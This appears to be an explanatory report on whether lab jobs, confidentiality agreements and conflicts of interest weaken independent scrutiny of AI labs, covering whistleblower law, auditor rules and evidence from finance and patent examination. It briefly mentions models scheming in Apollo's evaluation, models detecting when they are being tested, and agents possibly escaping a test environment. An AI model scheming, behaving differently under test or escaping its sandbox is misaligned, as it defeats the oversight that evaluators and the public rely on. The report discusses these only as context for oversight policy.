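Less than two weeks after the memo, on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable while government oversight was ineffective. Confidentiality agreements stopped these employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the dangers were not illegal.

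They asked labs to accept four principles. The first was to end agreements that forbid criticism about risk and not to retaliate against critics through their vested pay. The second was to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The third was to support a culture of open criticism while protecting trade secrets. The fourth, and most demanding, was not to punish employees for making confidential information about risks public if the lab had no adequate anonymous channel or the channel had failed.

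Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The prominent academics Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories revealed little about specific dangers. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage concerned Microsoft. Some staff thought it had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before anyone had tested the model properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might have prevented them from saying more. They may also have had few scandals to report and been worried mainly about what the labs would do later. Outsiders can't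 tell these explanations apart, which was part of the signatories' complaint.

Some former employees criticized OpenAI more specifically once they were free to. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One was Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) quotes his declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's exit practices. Saying this under the old agreement would likely have exposed Markov to a claim for damages.

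### Terms at other labs

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, but Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Like OpenAI, it would still honour mutual agreements.

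In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda describes signing one of these agreements when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He had no equity to lose and received a cash payment. The agreement was secret, and he later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. Anthropic released him when he asked. His case shows how a lab can buy silence cheaply and without threats, because departing employees may not expect to want to criticise it.

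Current practice is harder to establish because companies don't have to publish their exit terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing other dissent.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had scored eight AI companies' policies in more detail the previous November. Only three of the eight received any points for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports, and only three received any for protecting people who go to the press after other channels fail. None had committed to monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Scores were low partly because some companies kept their policies private.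 OpenAI had published its policy, while Anthropic and xAI told the institute that theirs were not public, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Even if an unpublished policy is excellent, researchers considering a job offer can't read it.

### Critics before and after joining

The best way to test whether lab jobs quiet critics would be to compare everything a group of outside critics said in public before and after joining labs. Nobody has assembled such a record for AI safety, but a few careers give some idea of what it might contain.

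Before he joined Anthropic, Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote about models that might only pretend to share their developers' goals. He now leads alignment science at Anthropic. In a September 2026 post, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Few outside critics have made a stronger general case against the labs, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Hubinger said this unprompted and on the record.

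Carlsmith was similarly candid about the danger in the essay that announced his move to Anthropic.

Jan Leike made his best-known criticism as he was leaving OpenAI in May 2024, writing that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Markov had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic when he attacked Altman.

In these four cases, the speakers continued to give general warnings, but their accusations about particular people or decisions concerned a former employer. Hubinger came closest to criticising his own company, but he named no decision that he thought was wrong. An accusation against a competitor can be true and useful, but it is much less risky for the speaker than one against their own employer, and may even please their new managers.

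Four people are too few to establish a general rule, and these four are probably unusual because each is known for having spoken out. A critic who joined a lab and stopped writing would leave nothing to quote. Leike and Markov had worked at a lab before, so they were not outside critics whom a lab had hired away. These cases also don't show what happens when a lab recruits someone who regularly advises legislators.

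### How to count testimony

No study seems to have followed expert witnesses on AI before and after they joined a lab. Starting one would be fairly easy, because legislatures publish witness lists and hearing transcripts.

The first step would be to record each witness's employer at the time of testimony, their previous employers and any equity they hold. Listing only current employers would be misleading. For example, the witnesses before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 included William Saunders, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Neither worked for a lab by then, but both had inside knowledge of OpenAI, which a table with only "company" and "independent" columns would not show.

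A fair count also needs a comparison group, because legislators have become more interested in AI. Suppose 20 critics join labs, and the number of times they testify falls from ten in total in the two years before to four in the two years after. Over the same period, the total for 20 similar critics who stayed outside rises from ten to 15. Those who joined would probably also have testified 15 times if they had stayed outside, so the better estimate of the loss is 11 appearances, rather than the six given by a simple before-and-after comparison.

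Even that understates the loss of independent testimony. The four remaining appearances were by lab employees, so all 15 independent appearances are gone. But committees rarely leave a witness's place unfilled. If other independent experts took 12 of those places and company representatives took three, legislators heard from independent experts only three fewer times. As with the replacement rate for researchers, we would also want to know whether the 12 substitutes understood frontier models as well as the people they replaced.

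What witnesses say matters more than how often they appear. Someone could remove names and employers from the transcripts and ask readers whether each witness names a company, offers evidence that others can check, or recommends anything that would burden their own employer. This would make it harder for readers to assume that lab employees are timid or that professors are brave.

A fall in testimony could have several explanations. Committees choose their witnesses, so they might stop inviting someone who joins a lab, even if the lab would have let that person speak freely. Researchers could ask witnesses about invitations they had declined. Private briefings would be much harder to count, and both lab employees and outside experts may have more influence there than at a televised hearing.

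### Letters and resignations

Lab employees have become much more willing to put their names to a warning. Seven people signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name in 2024. In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That number is equal to about a tenth of the combined staff the firm Glass.ai counted at four companies that year, though some signers may have worked elsewhere.

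A letter with many signatures protects everyone who signs it, because labs would find it very difficult to punish them all. Lab scientists have also joined academics in public warnings. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This is strong evidence that people who work at labs can say that AI is dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they can scrutinize their employers, since people can sign a statement about the whole industry without revealing anything about their own lab.

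People who resign can go further in their public criticism. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left with public warnings in February 2026. Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience that September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that he was leaving the industry. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

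Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any equity vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI as well. Giving up his unvested Anthropic equity made his warning more credible. Such warnings may be rare, since a colleague with four years of equity would have had much more to lose.

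He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to shortcuts. His post, which appeared in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, was mainly about what people in the labs believe. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how great the risks were, and that people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would behave responsibly.

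Outsiders could hardly have learned how a model's developers talk to each other any other way, since testing the model wouldn't reveal it. Hubinger's reply to Coxon confirmed part of the account from inside the company. But readers can't check a report of private conversations, and they can do little with Hubinger's 10% figure except note that someone well placed to judge believes it.

Independent testimony is useful because an outside evaluator, though often less informed about the company, can publish a method and a result for others to repeat. Coxon told Mills that models' ability to detect testing had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. Apollo Research had already identified the same problem from outside. The two accounts are more useful together because Coxon could report how ordinary the behaviour had become, and an evaluator can measure it.

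Warnings from former lab employees don't replace independent testimony. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date as labs release new models, their confidentiality duties usually continue, and most can resign in protest only once. An academic or evaluator can return to the same question with every new model, and can also report that a company has improved, which few people who resign in protest are asked to do. Coxon's departure added nobody to outside research, since he left the industry altogether. Some people who start or join outside groups after leaving a lab can both warn as former insiders and testify as independent witnesses.

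### Whistleblower protection in the United States

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, usually to an authority. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector employees are protected mainly when they report particular types of wrongdoing, which rarely cover unsafe AI models.

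They use OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as an example. Suppose an employee had noticed beforehand that the agents might escape the test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because a risky test is not necessarily illegal.

A bill before Congress would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would only need to reasonably believe they were reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness or a company's failure to deal with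 a specific danger to the public. They would have six years to bring a claim. The act would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute to keep such cases out of court.

The act covers contractors, so it might protect some partial insiders, such as a researcher with a contract like the one Ryan Greenblatt had with Anthropic. An evaluator who works for a nonprofit and has no contract of their own with the lab could be less clearly covered.

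In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. It was still pending in early November. Democrats then won majorities in both houses, and the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that it is unclear what form the investigations will take. Subpoenas could help some employees even without a new law, since a company would struggle to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone Congress had ordered to testify.

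Sayidali and colleagues write that most state whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations of the law, with New York as an exception. California's SB 53 was written for frontier AI, but it protects warnings about a danger only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing serious safety risks, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

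Even under a good law, retaliation is hard for an employee to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way her former colleagues may become more cautious about raising concerns.

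### Protection in the European Union

The European Union protects more people and gives them more ways to report problems. Its AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the act they learned about through their work, including contractors and former employees. They must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can go to a regulator without telling the company first, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

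The directive still covers only reports of breaches of the law. This limit matters less than it does in the United States, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A lab that ignored such a risk might be breaking the act before anyone was harmed. But most frontier lab staff work in the United States, and an employee in San Francisco who reported a breach to EU authorities might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

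Whistleblower laws also do little to protect the ordinary criticism that a researcher gives up by joining a lab. Suppose a former professor thinks her new employer has exaggerated the results of a safety test. If the exaggeration breaks no law and creates no immediate danger, a regulator may have no reason to accept her report, and she may have no legal right to publish criticism that she could have submitted to a journal while at her university.

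## Prospective lab jobs as a conflict of interest for evaluators and academics

An evaluator who is legally free to publish may still soften a finding because she would like to work for the company she is testing. This incentive to please a possible future employer is a prospective employment conflict, and it exists before anyone has offered a job. Most conflict-of-interest rules cover money people already have rather than jobs they would like. No published study has tested whether the hope of a job changes what AI evaluators find.

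### How a future job could influence a test

An evaluator makes many decisions that nobody else can easily check. With a week left before a deadline, she can try another way to make the model deceive her, or write up the results she has. She can call a result "a serious failure" or "an area for improvement", and put it in the public report or in a private memo to the company. Any of these choices may have a good technical reason, so a slightly lenient evaluator is hard to tell from a careful one, and she may not notice the leniency herself.

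The lab's staff see a lot of an outside researcher's work. They answer her questions and read her drafts, and some of them may later help decide whom to hire.

Suppose a lab job would pay an evaluator $300,000 a year more than her present one, and she would expect to stay for three years, for a total of $900,000 extra. If publishing a harsh report lowers her chance of getting the job from 20% to 15%, it costs her 0.05 × $900,000, or $45,000 on average. Better pay outside the labs would shrink this cost. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and if the pay gap were only $50,000 a year, the same report would cost her $7,500. But as a nonprofit, METR has no shares to offer, so its staff may still give up a lot of money by staying.

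The prospect of a lab job could also make evaluators more critical. Labs need people who can find faults before customers or attackers do, and publishing a fault demonstrates that ability better than anything on a CV. If a harsh report raises an evaluator's chance of a job from 20% to 25%, her expected gain from publishing it is $45,000, which gives her a reason to test harder. She might also exaggerate small faults to get noticed.

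A lab may admire people who find its faults but dislike seeing those faults in the news. An evaluator who wants a job there would then have an incentive to test thoroughly and tell the lab everything, but keep the public report mild. The public would learn little, even if the test was excellent.

We could tell these possibilities apart by comparing what evaluators reported about the lab they later joined with what they reported about other labs, much as economists have done with financial analysts and patent examiners. If the hope of a job makes people lenient, future recruits should have missed or played down more of that lab's faults than their colleagues did, but not more of other labs' faults. If finding faults gets people hired, future recruits should have found more real faults than their colleagues at every lab, including the one that hired them. If labs reward discretion, the private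 reports should be much tougher than the public ones.

### Access, contracts and personal ties

An evaluator who would never take a lab job may still have reasons to please a lab. METR is unusually open about this in its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies in order to preserve good relationships with them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

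Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't check whether the omitted claims were weak. The pressure to keep a lab's cooperation is also harder to manage than a prospective job, because it affects everyone at METR. If one evaluator is applying to a lab, her manager can give the work to someone else.

Access was even less secure in METR's early days. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's first tests for OpenAI and Anthropic were informal pilots, and METR had no formal arrangements or commitments about access. A lab could have declined to repeat the tests after an unwelcome result. A contract that guarantees access for several years would reduce this risk, but it would not make lab salaries less attractive.

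Repeat contracts have a similar effect. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, so it could lose future income by offending one. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments but could lose its free access and tokens. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose, so it will presumably need a steady supply of clients.

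Friendships between evaluators and lab staff are harder to regulate than contracts. Many evaluators have former colleagues on the safety teams they assess, and it is unpleasant to write that a friend's work is careless. But these friends may also tell evaluators where the weak points are, so separating the two groups completely could make tests worse.

Professors on leave at a lab are its employees. Those who plan to return to their universities may want to keep the lab's goodwill, because the lab can provide data, internships for their students and another period of leave. They may also return with equity in the lab and confidentiality duties to it. A headcount would then include them among independent academics despite these ties.

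Students of academics who consult for labs can have a conflict of interest without receiving any money. Suppose a doctoral student finds a flaw in a lab's model, and her supervisor consults for that lab. The supervisor may suggest a different topic, perhaps for good reasons, and the student needs the supervisor's reference to get any job. She has no payment to disclose, and if she changes topic, readers of her next paper would not know the flaw existed.

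These pressures can produce the same mild report as the hope of a job, but the patterns should differ. Dependence on access should affect everyone at an organisation, including people who don't want to work at a lab. Its effect should largely disappear when they test open-weight models, while the hope of a job would still matter if the developer was hiring.

### People who have moved

METR lists its staff by name on its website but not their former employers, so readers can't count moves from that page. The careers of better-known people show that they move in both directions:

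| Person | Earlier employer | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | METR |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
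| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |

The US institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of these people held other jobs in between. The list is too short and too skewed toward well-known people to show which direction is more common.

Balesni and Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Balesni had also co-written Apollo's December 2024 report on scheming, in which OpenAI's o1 was one of the models that schemed. OpenAI still hired him, so reporting a fault in public does not rule out a job there, though one case can't show whether the report helped him get it.

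None of these moves is evidence that anyone tested a model leniently. People may join a lab because they think its safety work is good, and someone who joins may previously have been its strictest evaluator.

### What evaluators' own rules cover

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out part of its conflict policy. Apollo refuses work in which payment depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it. The published rules don't cover jobs that staff might take later, although the full policy might.

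METR says it tries to reduce conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain in the relevant report. Disclosure works best when a conflict is unusual. It helps readers to know that one of six evaluators is married to a lab employee, but they learn very little from a note that all six might consider a lab job one day.

Equity is easier to deal with than the hope of being hired, which an evaluator can't sell. She can sell her shares, as Anthropic requires, or her employer can recuse her. Coefficient Giving, which funds research rather than testing models, bans its team from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

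Officials at public institutes must follow government rules on later jobs. US federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects a company's finances while they are negotiating a job with that company. After they leave, another law can stop them from representing the company to the government on matters they handled, but it generally lets them take the job.

European Union staff, including those at the AI Office, must report new jobs for two years after leaving. Their former institution can forbid a job or attach conditions to it if the work relates to what they did in their last three years there and could conflict with the institution's interests. UK civil servants need permission for some jobs for up to two years. These rules resemble a cooling-off period, a set time during which someone may not work for a company they oversaw. Nonprofit evaluators have no equivalent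 unless they write one into their contracts.

A cooling-off period would make a lab job less of a reward, because evaluators would have to wait for it and it might be gone by then. The delay would also give others time to check an evaluator's last report. But it would make evaluation a less attractive career. Suppose 40 of 100 evaluators chose the work partly because it could lead to a lab job. If a one-year ban discourages half of them, outside groups lose a fifth of their evaluators. Whether the ban is worth that loss depends on how lenient the remaining evaluators would have been without it, which nobody knows.

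Evaluation groups could instead leave less to each person's judgement. They could choose the tests and define a serious failure before seeing any results. A second evaluator with no plans to join a lab could then read the raw records and write a separate summary. This would help whether the leniency came from hopes of a job, friendship or fear of losing access, and nobody would have to admit a motive. However, each evaluation would be more expensive, and a fixed list of tests may miss unexpected problems.

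### What the law requires of auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's safety rules, including whether it follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks.

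Under the audit rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, describe any conflicts of interest they had, and explain how the auditor manages such conflicts. The rules don't cover taking a job at the developer after the audit. They also don't define a conflict of interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor who hopes for a job there would have to disclose that.

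California has gone further on employment. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), which became law in September 2026, the state will set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This would seem to cover an audit of a lab's compliance with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but probably not a university's test of a public chatbot.

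The California law forbids anyone working on an audit to seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. Auditors can't assess their own past work. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the matter under audit. If such a rule applied to METR, Joe Benton might have to wait a year before auditing the parts of Anthropic's work he was responsible for, but he could audit OpenAI's work immediately.

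Earlier versions of the bill banned auditors from accepting a job with the audited company within 12 months of completing the audit, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Legislators later replaced this with the ban that applies only during the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but she can plan throughout it to apply as soon as it ends.

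The state can remove auditors who break these rules from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence standards instead. Members of the public can report misconduct, and audit firms are not allowed to punish employees who do so. This could help expose leniency, because a colleague is more likely than an outsider to notice that someone has left out an awkward finding.

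The White House accord of September 2026 is far vaguer. Under it, each company's "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the company's controls work as intended and report to an independent committee of its board. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the one-page document names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for what they must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that it also does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

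| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Audits compulsory from 2028 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | Voluntary |
| Financial interests | Neither side may have one in the other | Banned if likely to impair independence | "Independent", with no definition |
| Auditors who recently worked for the company | Report must describe conflicts | 12-month limit on auditing matters they had been responsible for | No rule |
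| Job talks during the audit | Report must describe conflicts | Banned | No rule |
| Jobs after the audit | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Two people in the audit business have asked for tighter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's treatment of auditors a loophole and asks who will audit them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms could benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but the worry is reasonable because if a lab chooses and pays its auditor, a firm can win business by being lenient, even if none of its staff want to join the lab.

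Strict independence rules can also make qualified auditors harder to find. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to leave few qualified auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. A ban on later lab jobs could further reduce the number of safety researchers available as auditors. Labs might then hire auditors who have no conflicts of interest but don't understand the models well enough to find serious problems.

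### Academics' corporate ties

Studies of academics have mostly counted financial ties, which are easier to find than hopes of a job. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for research, which had helped tobacco companies improve their image and find sympathetic academics.

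The comparison suggests what could go wrong, but the count doesn't show that it has. The study counts a professor who once had a small grant from Google the same as one who relies on Google for most of a lab's budget. It also didn't compare the findings of funded and unfunded professors. Most of the professors did not work on AI safety, and the data predate ChatGPT and most of today's evaluation groups.

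*The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 78,000 papers on natural language processing and about 700 authors' CVs. Industry's presence among the authors was steady for years, then grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. This field is closer to the technology behind today's chatbots, but the study measured how many authors worked in industry, not whether their academic colleagues became less critical.

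In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) checked whether social media studies in leading journals disclosed their authors' ties to industry. About half of the studies had ties that could have been disclosed, such as past funding, collaboration or employment, but most of these ties did not appear in the published papers. Social media researchers, like AI safety researchers, often need a company's data to study its product. We don't know whether AI safety researchers disclose more. Many publish on websites and forums, which may have no disclosure rules.

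Even full disclosure would miss most prospective employment conflicts. Stanford's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* defines a financial interest by the financial relationships of staff, their partners and their dependent children. MIT (2017) adds up the pay, equity and sponsored travel that a researcher receives from each organisation. A doctoral student who plans to apply to OpenAI next year has no financial relationship with it, unlike a professor on paid leave there, but she may have more to lose by criticising the company.

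A university could ask researchers to disclose job applications and offers as well as income. It could also require professors returning from leave at a lab to sell their shares in it or stay out of studies of it for a year. These rules would cover the clearest cases and be much easier to enforce than a rule about researchers' hopes of a lab job.

### A study of evaluators' findings and later jobs

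Researchers could start with a list of serious faults that later became public, and check how many of them each evaluator had reported at the time. They would then compare evaluators who joined a lab within, say, two years with those who did not:

leniency = (future recruits' gap) − (other evaluators' gap)

Each group's gap is the share of faults it reported at other labs minus the share it reported at the hiring lab. Leniency is the future recruits' gap minus the other evaluators' gap. Suppose future recruits reported 70% of the faults at other labs and 50% at the lab they later joined, a gap of 20 percentage points, while other evaluators reported 70% and 65%, a gap of 5 points. Leniency would then be 15 points. A negative figure would suggest that labs were hiring the people who had been hardest on them.

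The second group is necessary because one lab's faults may be harder to find. But people may apply to a lab because they already trust it, and evaluators who trust a lab may look less hard for faults even if they aren't considering a job there. Evaluation groups could reduce this problem by assigning staff to labs at random, so that the most trusting people would not all end up testing the lab they admired.

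A bigger difficulty is that the study could detect only a large effect. METR, Apollo and the UK institute together had about 100 technical staff in the 2025 count. If a tenth of them moved to labs each year, a three-year study would have about 30 people to follow, spread over several labs. Many reports also have a dozen authors, so it would be hard to tell who had softened a sentence.

It would also need private drafts, because a finding that an evaluator dropped early would never appear in print. Those drafts would be hard to get. METR sorts information, including details of its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

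An experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give 100 evaluators the same invented test records, tell a random half that the developer was about to hire evaluators, and ask everyone to write a public summary. Readers who didn't know which evaluators had been told would rate how serious each summary made the model's faults sound. Participants might guess the purpose and try to look tough, so the result would probably understate any leniency.

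A second experiment could test whether labs punish or reward critics. Lab hiring managers would compare pairs of CVs that differed only in whether the candidate had publicly reported a serious fault in the lab's own model. The managers might also give the answer that looks respectable, but a preference for the candidate who had not reported a fault would still be informative.

The Illinois law may eventually provide better records. Auditors' reports must list everyone who worked on the audit, and developers must publish the reports with only limited redactions. If developers leave the names in, anyone will be able to check from 2028 which auditors later joined companies they had audited, and what they had written about those companies.

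## Evidence from finance and patent examination

Economists have compared the decisions of rating analysts, patent examiners and government lawyers with the jobs those people later took. Some studies found that people favoured the organisations that later hired them, while others found that people who left for industry had been tougher or more accurate than their colleagues. Both findings can be true, because someone can be strict with everyone except the company she hopes to join. None of the studies covers AI researchers.

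### Linking decisions to later jobs

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale whose steps are called notches. Suppose an analyst at one agency rates ten companies that a second agency also rates. Her ratings are half a notch lower than the second agency's for nine of the companies and half a notch higher for the tenth, which hires her a year later. She has been a full notch more generous to her future employer than to the others. Averaging her ten ratings would hide this favour, because her average is 0.4 notches lower than the second agency's.

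One analyst's case is weak evidence, because the tenth company may really have been safer than the second agency thought. Such errors should mostly cancel out across hundreds of analysts, unless analysts tend to join companies they already admire. A good study therefore also looks for patterns that admiration can't explain, such as analysts becoming more lenient when companies are hiring.

### Rating analysts who joined companies they had rated

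*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) made this comparison for analysts who left rating agencies to work at companies they had rated. It measured how the gap between their ratings and other agencies' ratings changed. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but there was no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies.

Cornaggia and colleagues checked the inflated ratings against market measures of the companies' credit quality and found that the ratings had become less informative. If the analysts had rated these companies highly because they knew something good about them that other agencies had missed, the ratings should have been especially informative.

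Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, estimate a small effect, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings. A slightly inflated rating may still matter to an investor who can only buy bonds above a certain grade.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

Tabakovic and Wollmann's own study found a larger effect. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent covers. Most inventors pay a law firm to handle the application, and these firms like to recruit former examiners. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions but rarely has time to check them properly.

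The study covers just over a million patent applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015. The office granted 63% of them. Tabakovic and Wollmann matched the examiners to lists of licensed patent practitioners to find out who had left and which firm had hired them. Examiners who later became practitioners had handled 7% of the applications.

Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms, a relative increase of about 13–18%. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's overall grant rate and each firm's usual success rate.

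A simplified version of their model shows what could still go wrong:

protection granted = *θ* × (wish to work for the firm) + what the examiner thinks the firm deserves

Favouritism means that *θ* is greater than zero. But nobody can observe whether an examiner wants to join a firm, and the examiner may want to because the firm's applications are good. The two terms would then rise together, and a study could find favouritism where there was none. Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several checks for this and other errors.

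| Rival explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners chose easy applications from firms they liked | How the office assigns applications | Close to random within each specialist unit |
| Examiners admired the particular firm that hired them | Grants to other firms in the same postcode, which had not hired them | 5.0 points higher |
| The leniency had nothing to do with jobs | Years of strong and weak job growth | 16 points in strong years, 7.4 in weak ones |
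| Good applications made examiners want to join a firm | Grants to firms near the examiner's old university | Higher, but only among examiners who later left |
| Firms that recruit examiners file different kinds of application | Only firms that hired at least one examiner | Still 7.6 points higher |

The university check works because examiners tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and they had chosen their university before they saw any applications. It doesn't completely rule out local loyalty, because the examiners most attached to their home region may also be the most likely to leave the office and return there. But loyalty would not explain why the leniency doubled in years when firms were hiring.

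Leniency also affected how much the patents covered. During a typical examination, the shortest independent claim (a statement of what the patent protects) grows by about 65 words as the applicant adds qualifications that narrow it. Examiners required their future employers to add 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words. The claim text contained errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct, so this result is less reliable than the one on grant rates.

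Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21–27% fewer citations from other inventors, which suggests that the inventions were weaker. But in general, patents granted by examiners who later became practitioners received 6–9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. These future practitioners may have been better examiners than average, except when they were dealing with a firm they might join.

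This can happen without a secret deal, because examiners may avoid annoying people from whom they will soon want a job. Many could also earn a lot more as patent attorneys, who can start on as much as $160,000, compared with roughly $75,000 to $104,000 for an examiner with two years' experience.

### Toughness as a way to win a job

In the rival account, good work rather than leniency gets people hired. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, credit this theory to Che (1995) and Salant (1995). In one version, officials master complicated rules because private employers will pay for that knowledge. In another, officials learn nothing that employers want, but employers can't observe ability directly, so they judge candidates by their results. In both versions, a regulator could benefit from its staff's hopes of leaving, even if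 it keeps losing its best people.

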